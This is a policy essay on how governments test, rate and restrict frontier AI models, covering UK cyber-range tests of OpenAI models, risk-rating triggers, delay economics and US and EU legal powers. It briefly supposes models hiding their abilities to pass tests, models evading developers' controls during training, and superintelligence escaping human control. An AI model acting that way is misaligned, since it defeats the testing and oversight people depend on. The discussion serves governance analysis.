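The civilian testing body in the US is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that those agreements did not cover every frontier developer or provide for public reporting of the tests.

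Under the executive order, the Commerce Department is only consulted on the new arrangements, and the NSA makes the key decision. That division makes some sense for hacking, where the NSA has the secrets and the specialists. CAISSI is the more natural choice to test for other dangers, such as biological weapons or models that resist control, but it is poorly equipped to do so. The centre is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), which carried an Associated Press story from November.

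The same story, which also appeared as PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), revealed that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This direct line could help the White House get test results quickly in an emergency, but it could also let political staff influence which models the centre tests or how it describes the results. Even if they never did, a company that received a bad result could plausibly blame political interference, and without published research the centre would have little evidence to defend itself.

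The US government has continued testing models despite these problems. Forlini reports that it worked closely with OpenAI before the July release of GPT-5.6 and that Google gave it early access to a model called 3.5 Flash Cyber. The public has learned little about what the testers found.

The UK institute also depends on developers' cooperation. It consults the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence agency, and tests models before and after release. Its main advantage over CAISI is that it publishes detailed results and discloses its own mistakes. Ministers and developers can use its tests to inform their decisions, but the institute is a research body, not a regulator.

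### The UK tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

On December 1, 2026, the institute published its most demanding check yet of a developer's rating. The test, Zero Energy, is a cyber range, a simulated network that a model must break into without human help. It represents the office network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

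The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers three OpenAI models, which the institute tested with their cyber safeguards off. In earlier ranges, the testers had left a weak route for the model to find, but the Zero Energy range had none, so a model had to discover a way in that the range's builders did not know about.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
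|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. The medians are a better guide to what an attacker could expect than GPT-6.2 Astra's best run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes, cost about $50 and received the most attention in news reports. Even a cost of $429 would deter hardly any attackers. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. The institute had not seen models do this in its ranges before.

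Models are also improving quickly. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that in April Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network. The institute had expected the new range to remain difficult for a long time, but two models have now solved it in every completed run. The success rate can therefore no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one, although time and cost still can. The NSA's classified benchmark will have the same problem unless somebody keeps making it harder.

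A setup error makes the result harder to interpret because it gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended. They began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold, though without any passwords. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists other limits. The network had automated defences but no security team watching it. It was also smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users. The next version will have separate tests for attacks that start outside the network and attacks that start from a foothold.

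The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating. The results are mainly evidence for one of the two conditions in OpenAI's definition, which is carrying out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish. That evidence is weaker because the models had a head start and because the target, without defenders, was less hardened than a well-run company. The test provides little evidence about the other condition, which requires success against many real systems. Even so, the models always found routes that the builders had not planned. This makes the rating considerably more credible than it was when outsiders had mainly OpenAI's own account and Irregular's mixed results.

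The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, so its test did not check OpenAI's separate judgement that the models were safe to release. That judgement depends on the safeguards. To check it, a government would have to try to get past the safeguards in the public version and look at who can use the less restricted version.

The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13. OpenAI published its safety report for the model on November 17, and the institute published its results two weeks later. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI told the Guardian it had launched the model with tighter safeguards for higher-risk cyber requests than the tested version had. The institute's results for GPT-6 Astra came out 89 days after OpenAI released that model on September 3.

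Officials can receive findings in confidence before the public does, so these delays may not have delayed a government decision. But OpenAI's safety report came only four days after the November tests ended. If the institute had found something alarming, ministers would have had less than a working week to understand it and persuade the company to wait, so testers need earlier access if they want to influence a release.

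### Secret tests and public rules

Governments have strong reasons to keep the test problems secret. A developer that knew them could train a model to do well or badly on them, and even an honest developer might include them in its training data by accident, as seems to have happened with ExploitBench. Attackers could also use a detailed hacking test as a guide. And if the government has based a test on intelligence about a hostile state's methods, publishing it would show that state what the government knows.

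These reasons apply much less to the rules around the tests. A developer planning a release needs to know roughly which abilities will make its model a covered frontier model, how long officials will take to answer, and who will see its secrets. Outsiders need the same information to judge whether the government treats companies alike. Tom's Hardware reports that Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the order could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. His concern has some basis, because the Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and Anthropic had sued.

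The executive order calls for a classified benchmarking process but not a classified framework, so the White House could publish the framework without amending the order. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more generally that the public should not have to accept claims about AI on "institutional faith" when verifiable evidence is possible.

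Publishing an exact passing score would be unwise because a company could aim to finish just below it. A description of the relevant abilities in words would be harder to game, and developers would still know what to expect. The government could also announce, some weeks after each release, whether it had tested the model and for how long. If the NSA wrongly cleared a model, outside researchers would then at least know that it had made a judgement they could question, whereas under the present rules they may not learn that the NSA tested the model at all.

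## How a risk rating could trigger a restriction

A rating and an outside test help officials judge how dangerous a model is, but officials also need to know how to respond. Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary 30-day testing window, gives them little guidance. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that it is unclear what happens if the 30 days run out before the testers finish, or if the developer and the government still disagree. The developer could apparently release the model anyway, at the risk of angering the administration.

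When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out a Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra, no law required a delay. A trigger written in advance would settle such cases, but if a high rating automatically cost a company a month of sales, the company would have a reason to avoid that rating, and the government might lose its best source of early warning.

### What should start a restriction

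An automatic trigger starts a restriction whenever a stated condition, such as a Critical rating, occurs. Officials cannot waive it for a company they favor, and developers know in advance what to expect. But somebody has to write the condition before seeing the model, so it may soon be out of date. A discretionary trigger lets an official weigh the facts, but also put off an unpleasant decision. Mengesha and colleagues note that disputes over where a threshold lies, or whether anyone has crossed it, have blocked joint action in climate negotiations. They expect the same with AI, because outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has reached a threshold.

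It makes sense to automate mild measures and leave severe ones to an official. A voluntary Chinese framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, takes roughly this approach. Zhang and colleagues write that a model approaching a "yellow line" gets stronger protections and more oversight, while crossing a "red line" can lead to restrictions on release or further development.

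The government also has to decide whether to base the trigger on capability or residual risk. A trigger based only on capability would have held back GPT-6 Astra however good its safeguards were. A trigger based only on residual risk would have depended on OpenAI's own judgement that the safeguards were sufficient, so officials might never have examined the model. A successful test shows that a model has a capability, but someone may later find a new way around its safeguards. A high capability rating should therefore start an inquiry, and the residual risk should determine how severe the restriction is.

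A developer's risk rating could trigger a short restriction on a model, which officials could extend only if outside testers agreed with the rating. Waiting for the testers before acting would lose the time gained from the developer's warning. But the rating alone is a poor basis for a long restriction, because the developer may have been overcautious.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it usually will be. A developer that must prove its model is safe may never succeed, because failed attacks in tests prove little, while a government that must prove the model is dangerous may succeed only after an attack. The burden could instead shift from the developer to the government over time. During the hold, the developer would have to show that it had done the required tests and secured the weights. After that, the government would have to justify every extension.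 A developer that had skipped the tests would stay under the hold, so skipping them would not help it avoid a restriction.

The scheme below applies these choices to OpenAI's two levels. It is an illustration, and no government has adopted it.

| What officials know | Measure | How it starts | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer cannot rule out High | Notification | Automatically | Tests show that the model is below High |
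| The developer cannot rule out Critical | Notification and a waiting period before wider use | Automatically | After a fixed number of days, unless an official extends it |
| Outside testers confirm Critical, and the safeguards work only for users the company can vet | Access for vetted users only | An official decides | Operators repair the flaws at risk, or better safeguards pass a test |
| The safeguards of a Critical model fail while the public is using it | Suspension | An official decides, and a court reviews the order soon afterwards | The repaired safeguards pass repeat tests |
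| A model in training evades its developer's controls, or the developer cannot protect the weights | Halt to training | An official decides, and a court reviews the order soon afterwards | The developer finds the cause, and outside testers confirm the repair |

Every restriction should expire on a fixed date unless officials give reasons for extending it. Otherwise, officials who fear blame could leave it in place indefinitely. The countdown should pause while the company withholds evidence, so that the company cannot stall until the restriction lapses.

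### When a delay is worth its cost

The numbers in this example are invented. A regulator thinks a new model has a 1% chance of contributing to a cyberattack that does $50 billion of damage. Delaying the release by 30 days would let hospitals and power companies repair their worst security flaws first, which would cut the chance to 0.4%. The delay would cost society $150 million, mainly because customers would go without a useful tool.

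The expected harm is the chance of the attack multiplied by the damage. It is $500 million without the delay and $200 million with it. The delay therefore saves $300 million, twice what it costs. In general, a delay is worth ordering when:

fall in the chance of harm × size of the harm > cost of the delay

A delay that costs $150 million is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of a $50 billion loss by more than 0.3 percentage points. If the regulator's estimates were ten times too high, and the true chances were 0.1% without the delay and 0.04% with it, the expected saving would be only $30 million, less than the delay costs. Experts could easily be wrong by that much, so the regulator cannot rely on the formula in a close case.

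It is still useful because it makes the regulator say what the delay is for. If nobody will repair anything during the 30 days, or if an equally capable open-weight model is coming out next week, delaying even a very dangerous model would hardly reduce the chance of harm.

The formula also helps a regulator decide when to end a restriction. Suppose operators have already made the easiest repairs, so a second 30 days would cut the chance only from 0.4% to 0.25%. That would save an expected $75 million but cost another $150 million, so the regulator should lift the restriction after the first 30 days.

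A quick outside test can be worth a lot. Suppose the 1% is an average of two equally likely cases. Either the model is harmless, or it is dangerous and the delay would cut the chance of an attack from 2% to 0.8%, which saves $600 million. The regulator doesn't know which case is true but could find out with a five-day test. At $5 million a day, the policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Net gain if dangerous | Net gain if harmless | Average |
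|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the model for 30 days | $450 million | –$150 million | $150 million |
| Hold it for five days, then continue only if the test finds danger | $450 million | –$25 million | $212.5 million |

The test adds $62.5 million to the average gain. Real tests are less reliable, and a model that hides its abilities could pass one, so the true advantage would be smaller. But employing government testers costs far less than that. The calculation supports using the developer's rating to start a short hold and an outside test to decide whether the hold continues.

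One objection is that averaging makes a 1% chance of losing $50 billion count the same as a certain loss of $500 million. A government may reasonably pay more than the formula suggests to avoid a disaster from which the country could not recover. That would justify a longer delay for a model that might help cause a pandemic than for one that might help criminals steal money, even if the expected losses were the same.

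### Why a developer might rate its model too low

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the 30-day delay costs the developer $300 million. This is more than it costs society, because some of the developer's lost sales go to its rivals. Suppose also that the government has a one-in-five chance of finding out if the developer deliberately rates the model too low. The developer then expects to pay a fifth of the sanction on average, so under-rating is profitable if the sanction is less than $1.5 billion ($300 million divided by 0.2).

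American penalties are far below $1.5 billion. California's maximum is $1 million, so reaching that sum would take 1,500 separate violations. Better detection would not help much, because a company that was caught every time and fined $1 million would still be $299 million better off. The House reporting bill's penalty of $2 million a day would take 750 days to reach $1.5 billion. The European Union's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover would reach it for a company with a turnover of $50 billion. In its legislative proposal *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) recommends penalties that rise with repeated violations and worldwide revenue, but gives no figures.

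This calculation probably exaggerates the temptation. A company caught lying about a dangerous model would also lose customers and staff, and many of the people who do the ratings care about getting them right. But staff can produce a false rating without lying, by choosing the more generous of two scoring methods or deciding that a borderline result needs more study. Investigators would struggle to prove that such choices were dishonest, so the chance of punishment may be well below one in five.

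Audits would make discovery more likely. If the government caught half of all cases, a sanction above $600 million would be enough. But a company that picks and pays its own auditor may pick a lenient one, which Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping". Anthropic proposes that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, especially when the stakes are high.

Employees are another good source, since those who ran the tests know the results. Anthropic's framework would require developers to keep anonymous internal channels for complaints. It would also ban retaliation and any contract that stops staff from reporting to the authorities. These protections cost little and may do more than a moderate increase in fines.

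Instead of a fine, the sanction could be a temporary ban on releasing the company's next model. In the example, each day off the market costs the company $10 million, so a 150-day ban would cost it $1.5 billion. However, the ban would also punish the company's customers.

Liability gives the company a further reason to be careful. Skipping the delay raises the chance of a $50 billion harm by 0.6 percentage points. If the company expected to pay for all the damage, this would add $300 million to its expected costs and cancel the whole gain from under-rating. But if it could pay only $10 billion before going bankrupt, the added expected cost would be $60 million, and the sanction for under-rating would still have to exceed $1.2 billion. Victims would also have to prove that the model contributed to the attack, which may be difficult when the attackers have hidden the evidence.

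Governments can also make it less risky for companies to be honest. Zhang and colleagues note that under the European Code of Practice, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The same rule could protect a company that corrects an honest mistake in a rating. For deliberate under-rating, the reduction in the penalty has to be smaller. If the full fine is $2 billion and the government catches one case in five, a company that stays silent faces an expected fine of $400 million. A reduced fine of $350 million would give the company a reason to confess, but under-rating would still be unprofitable because the fine exceeds the $300 million gain. If the reduced fine were $100 million, a company could under-rate its model, sell it for a month, confess and keep most of the profit.

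The simplest remedy may be to start the 30-day waiting period when the developer gives notice. A company that reports a possible Critical rating 25 days before its planned launch would then lose only five days of sales, or $50 million in the example, and a sanction above $250 million would deter it from hiding the rating. Because OpenAI gave early notice for GPT-6 Astra, a wait starting on August 6 would have delayed the release by only two days.

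### Power to block a release

Anthropic published its framework on June 10, 2026, together with *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft and argues that the models should have to pass technical tests. He says the government should block or reverse the release of a model that does not meet high safety standards.

The framework applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It covers biological weapons, cyberattack, loss of control, and automated research that could make those dangers worse. At least every six months, developers would publish a report on the risk that remains after safeguards. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted report, test the company's most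 capable models, and publish any disagreement.

For the power to block a model, Anthropic offers a range of options. In its main design, an agency could act in four situations:

- the developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator did not get enough time or access;
- the developer's assessment or the independent one found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the safeguards working.

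The agency could then seek fines or a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the violation. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on a model already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court for these remedies, with temporary orders available when danger is imminent. They could also bar the agency from acting on its own view of the risk.

The rule about time and access is valuable because it stops a company from benefiting by giving evaluators too little of either. The limit on the agency's own judgement is harder to defend. If an intelligence service learned that criminals had found a way around a model's safeguards, the agency could not use that knowledge unless an evaluator or the developer reached the same conclusion. The limit would protect companies from political favouritism, but court review and the framework's requirement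 to treat equally capable models alike would provide much of the same protection.

The framework is also less strict than the comparison with aircraft suggests. An airliner needs a certificate before it carries passengers, but under the court-enforcement option a developer could release its model unless the agency won a court order. The framework also doesn't expressly require the evaluator to finish the evaluation before the release. The government would have the burden of proof, although developers would have to provide most of the evidence.

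OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the main difference is that OpenAI's evaluator could not block a release. The institute adds that policymakers would still have to build much of what OpenAI's system needs, including the bodies that would assess models. An evaluator without blocking power could still embarrass a company or alert a regulator, but a company facing a loss of $300 million might accept the embarrassment.

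### A waiting period for AI that builds AI

Amodei (2026) went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. A second essay in November outlined legislation. The main new concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement.

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes the CEO's plan. Developers would assess a frontier model's risks whenever they begin training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block releases, internal use and training runs that posed an unacceptable risk. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. The last two principles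 are a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement and a broader limit on how fast the industry's models improve.

The speed limit could be a waiting period during which a developer may not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Amodei suggests that the law require 60 to 90 days. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Its shorter waiting period is understandable, since a company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals, which is also a good argument for a law that binds all of them.

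How much the wait would slow progress depends on how often developers produce a significantly better model. If a developer finishes one every four months, a 90-day wait leaves about a month in which the newest model can help build its successor, while a 14-day wait leaves more than three months. Older models could help throughout, so the rule would slow the feedback from each model to the next without stopping research. The rule is fairly easy to state, but inspectors would need access to a company's internal records to check compliance.

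Amodei had suggested two methods for the broader limit in September. The government could cap the computing power that companies use to make models more capable, or it could block models that reach a capability threshold without safety and security to match. Parekh reports that Amodei now prefers the second method because it rewards companies for making models safer. Parekh calls the combined plan "something close to a license to train" because an agency could stop a training run even without an imminent danger.

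Unlike a cap on computing power, risk thresholds reward safety work. But they also increase the incentive to understate risk, because a blocked training run could cost a company far more than a delayed launch. The plan therefore depends on the evaluators inside the companies, who could see test results before managers had settled on a rating. This would make it much riskier for a company to give a false rating.

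In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Amodei's plan is for companies to slow down while export controls and better security preserve the American lead.

### Limits based on how well a model predicts text

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published their own proposal on November 30, the same day as Amodei's second essay. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that they wrote they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had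 sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable.

The suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads part of a text and gives a probability to each possible next word. If it gave the next three words in the text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64. The cube root of that is 1/4, and perplexity is the inverse, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

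Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures going back to GPT-3.5. He proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and that no company pass a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR researcher who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure but prefers it to computing power. Companies keep finding ways to train better models with the same number of chips, and a cap on computing power would miss that progress.

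Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Developers measure loss before reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems, so it misses much of what makes a model capable. Companies could also game it easily. Finally, a limit on loss would push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit would not cover.

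Kaplan's objections are strong. Two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in hacking skill if only one had been trained on hacking tasks. Perplexity would work better as an early trigger for scrutiny than as the condition for a restriction. Developers can measure it before the later training that teaches a model many of its dangerous skills, so officials could respond to a large fall by booking testers and asking about security. Companies would also have less reason to game the measure if it led only to a test.

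The proposal's larger weakness is enforcement. Parekh observes that OpenAI names no government role, no waiting period and no means of enforcement. The technology writer Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh, since companies need a shared measure before anyone can enforce a shared limit. But under the proposal, the company that profits from exceeding a limit would also decide whether its safeguards were good enough.

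### An outright ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, would not leave that decision to companies. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

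A ban avoids arguments about whether safeguards are good enough, because no safeguard would make a prohibited system legal. Officials would still have to decide whether a system had a precursor trait. The developer would often be the first to know, and would have a very strong incentive to hide it. If a model were worth a hypothetical $20 billion to its developer and the government caught one violation in five, the fine would have to exceed $100 billion to deter violations. Hardly any company could pay that, so a ban would have to rely on inspectors, control of computing hardware and perhaps criminal penalties for executives.

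The case for the ban is strongest for anyone who thinks that superintelligent AI could escape human control permanently. Delaying such a system by 90 days would help little if nobody knew how to make it safe by then. The case for banning the precursor traits is weaker, particularly if current products already have some of them. Casar's narrower ban is closer to Amodei's plan, since both aim to prevent AI from improving itself without people. But unlike a waiting period, which expires even if nobody has solved the safety problem, a ban stays until Congress repeals it.

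### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. Sacks, a venture capitalist, was President Trump's AI czar until March 2026 and still advises him. In June, Axios had expected critics to accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its dominance (*Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals have been received coolly outside the company.

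The simplest objection is that costly rules keep small companies out of the market. Anthropic's framework largely avoids this by exempting developers below its revenue and spending thresholds. A subtler objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that a rule slowing every frontier developer also protects whichever one is ahead. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei called for a slowdown. A rival about to overtake Anthropic would lose more from a 90-day wait than Anthropic would.

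Anthropic's self-interest is a good reason to examine the details of its proposals, such as who writes the thresholds and who chooses the evaluators, but it is weaker evidence against regulation itself. Amodei accepts that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves, and would give the blocking power to the government. Karpf also objects to letting the industry police itself, so the natural response to Karpf's criticism is a more independent regulator, which is the opposite of what Sacks wants.

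In September, Sacks argued that developers should slow down on their own if they thought their products were dangerous. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes him as saying that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he would rely on product liability, not government approval, to discipline companies. The European Union's strict product liability rules, which start on December 9, will give some evidence of how well liability works for AI.

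Courts can impose liability without predicting which abilities will be dangerous, and a company cannot escape it by giving its model a low risk rating. Liability works well for harms that a developer can afford to pay for, but badly for a $50 billion harm, because the company may go bankrupt before paying and because compensation comes after the damage. Amodei would keep liability alongside regulation, so that obeying the rules would not protect a company from lawsuits. The combination is better than either alone, since liability covers dangers that the regulator failed to foresee and the regulator can act before anyone has a reason to sue.

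Congress may be unable to enact AI regulation soon. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation they passed. Unless enough Republicans joined Democrats to override a veto, officials facing a dangerous model in 2027 would have to rely on powers Congress granted for other purposes.

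## Legal powers to delay, restrict or shut down a model

No US statute clearly allows an official to hold back an AI model because it is dangerous. Executive Order 14409 does not authorise licensing either, so the government would have to rely on laws about sensitive exports, military supplies and foreign threats. The European Union has a law for general-purpose models, and legislators in Washington and London have proposed shutdown powers. Most of these powers apply only once a model is on the market or has caused trouble, so a government warned of a danger before then could not use them.

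### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. The department usually publishes a list of the items it controls. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that the company now needs a licence for a particular export. BIS doesn't need a court order or a public consultation first, so this is probably the fastest power the US government has over a model. The department used this power in June 2026 against two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

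When someone in Canada queries a model on a server in Virginia, the model stays in Virginia. To treat this as an export, the department has to classify the model as controlled "technology" and count access to it as a "release" of that technology. The order can then also cover foreign users inside the United States, because releasing controlled technology to a foreign national there is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. US citizens and permanent residents are not covered.

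The letter relied on two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

The letter did not bar Americans from using either model. But Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, writing for Lawfare, called the practical effect "a global kill switch". A company that had already verified its customers' citizenship could keep selling to Americans, so the same letter might have much less effect next time.

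The export rules set no end date for such a letter. The company can apply for a licence, and the government normally has to decide on the application or refer it to the president within 90 days. The company can also appeal to the under secretary who runs BIS. Courts have a smaller role than usual because Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 act from the law that normally governs court review of agency decisions. A company can still argue in court that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

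### Why lawyers doubt the export theory

Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export law unprecedented. Mayer Brown doubts the first legal step, which treats a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology, because the department had never done so. The statute defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter did not identify that item.

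The second step looks weaker still. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, all still on its website, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if the user never receives the technology or source code. A person who uses Fable gets an answer without ever seeing the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that "potential access" to technology is not a release.

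The department could reply that access to American models gradually gives away the technology, because foreign laboratories copy them through "distillation", which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. But the export rules already deal with a similar risk in ordinary software. Giving a finished program to a foreign national in the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from the program to its source code.

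Mayer Brown also points to the Remote Access Security Act, a pending bill that would give BIS power over remote access. The bill is evidence that BIS lacks this power now, but it is weaker evidence than the advisory opinions because legislators sometimes propose a law only to settle doubt about existing law.

The order's reach is another problem. The military intelligence provision covers a short list of countries, but the letter required a licence for every foreign national, including Canadians. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking skills gave the government factual grounds to worry about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for requiring a licence worldwide for that reason. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the order struck down.

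Anthropic might also argue that Fable was exempt as widely distributed software. This is hard to reconcile with the argument about access, because a company that says its customers never receive the model can't easily say that it has published the model.

Rozenshtein has suggested, as another basis, that a single answer may be controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop a controlled item. This avoids the argument over release, because the user clearly receives the answer. It would not have supported the June letter, which was aimed at the models and did not mention particular answers, but it could support a narrower order in future.

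Export law fits model weights much better, since sending them abroad or giving them to a foreign employee is probably a release. The department therefore has a fairly strong legal case for stopping a company from moving a dangerous model to a foreign data centre, but a weak one for stopping a product launch. It could also publish a general rule. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS use a temporary holding category in its control list, with technical criteria that apply to every developer. This would take longer than sending a letter, but companies would know in advance which models the government was worried about.

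### The Defense Production Act and emergency economic powers

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is designed to make companies produce things. The president, or an official with delegated power, can order a company to put a government contract ahead of its other work if this promotes national defence. A company can ask for an exception but generally has to obey in the meantime. A wilful violation carries a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

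An official could use the act to make a cloud company give government testers computing time immediately. Forbidding the release of a model would be a very strained use of it. The act lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, so a creative lawyer might argue that the government can reassign chips from a training run to defence work. But before controlling how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption. Finding that a model is dangerous would not meet that test.

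The Defense Production Act is more useful for getting information. One section lets the government demand records and testimony about the industrial base. Executive Order 14110 used that section to collect test results from AI developers, and the section remained in force after the order was revoked. Congress grants most of the act's powers for a few years at a time, so officials would first have to check that the powers they needed had not lapsed.

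The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is the basis of most American sanctions. To use it, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The government can then block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, and it can do so within a day. The emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, which presidents often do. A company can sue or ask the Treasury for a licence.

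This act suits online models better than export law in one respect, because American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. Harvard Law Review still considers it a weaker legal basis than the export rules. An amendment to the act protects the free flow of "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. An existing emergency order on communications technology, from 2019, was designed to keep foreign technology out of the United States rather than to restrict exports of American technology. The Treasury also has no equivalent of the quick letter that export officials can send to a single company.

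The requirement of a foreign threat is the larger obstacle. The government could easily show such a threat if Chinese spies were using an American model to attack power companies, but would struggle to if an American company were about to release a model that had escaped during testing. None of the three statutes clearly lets the government stop an American company from using its own model internally, where a loss of control would probably begin.

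### The European Union's power to restrict or recall a model

The AI Act gives the European Commission powers over general-purpose models, and the Commission's AI Office exercises them. Under Article 91 the Commission can demand documents and information from a model's provider. If these don't show whether the provider is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it test the model. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by sending the AI Office an alert about a specific risk.

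Article 93 lets the Commission tell a provider to meet its legal duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also covers products that customers already have. The article uses the word "request", but a provider that refuses faces fines under the act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

The Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" based on its own tests before it can tell a provider to reduce a risk. Oddly, for a restriction or recall, the text requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission would be unwise to treat a recall as the easier option, because EU courts also check that a measure is proportionate.

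A provider normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts. In an urgent case, the Commission can act first and hear the provider afterwards. The AI Office can also open a "structured dialogue" and accept binding promises from the provider, which may be quicker than a contested decision. The act sets no maximum length for a restriction. A provider has about two months to challenge it in the EU's General Court, and the restriction stays in force unless the court suspends it.

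These powers took effect on August 2, 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the duties that the Commission can enforce with them. The Commission does not appear to have restricted, withdrawn or recalled any model yet, so nobody knows how fast it would act in an emergency.

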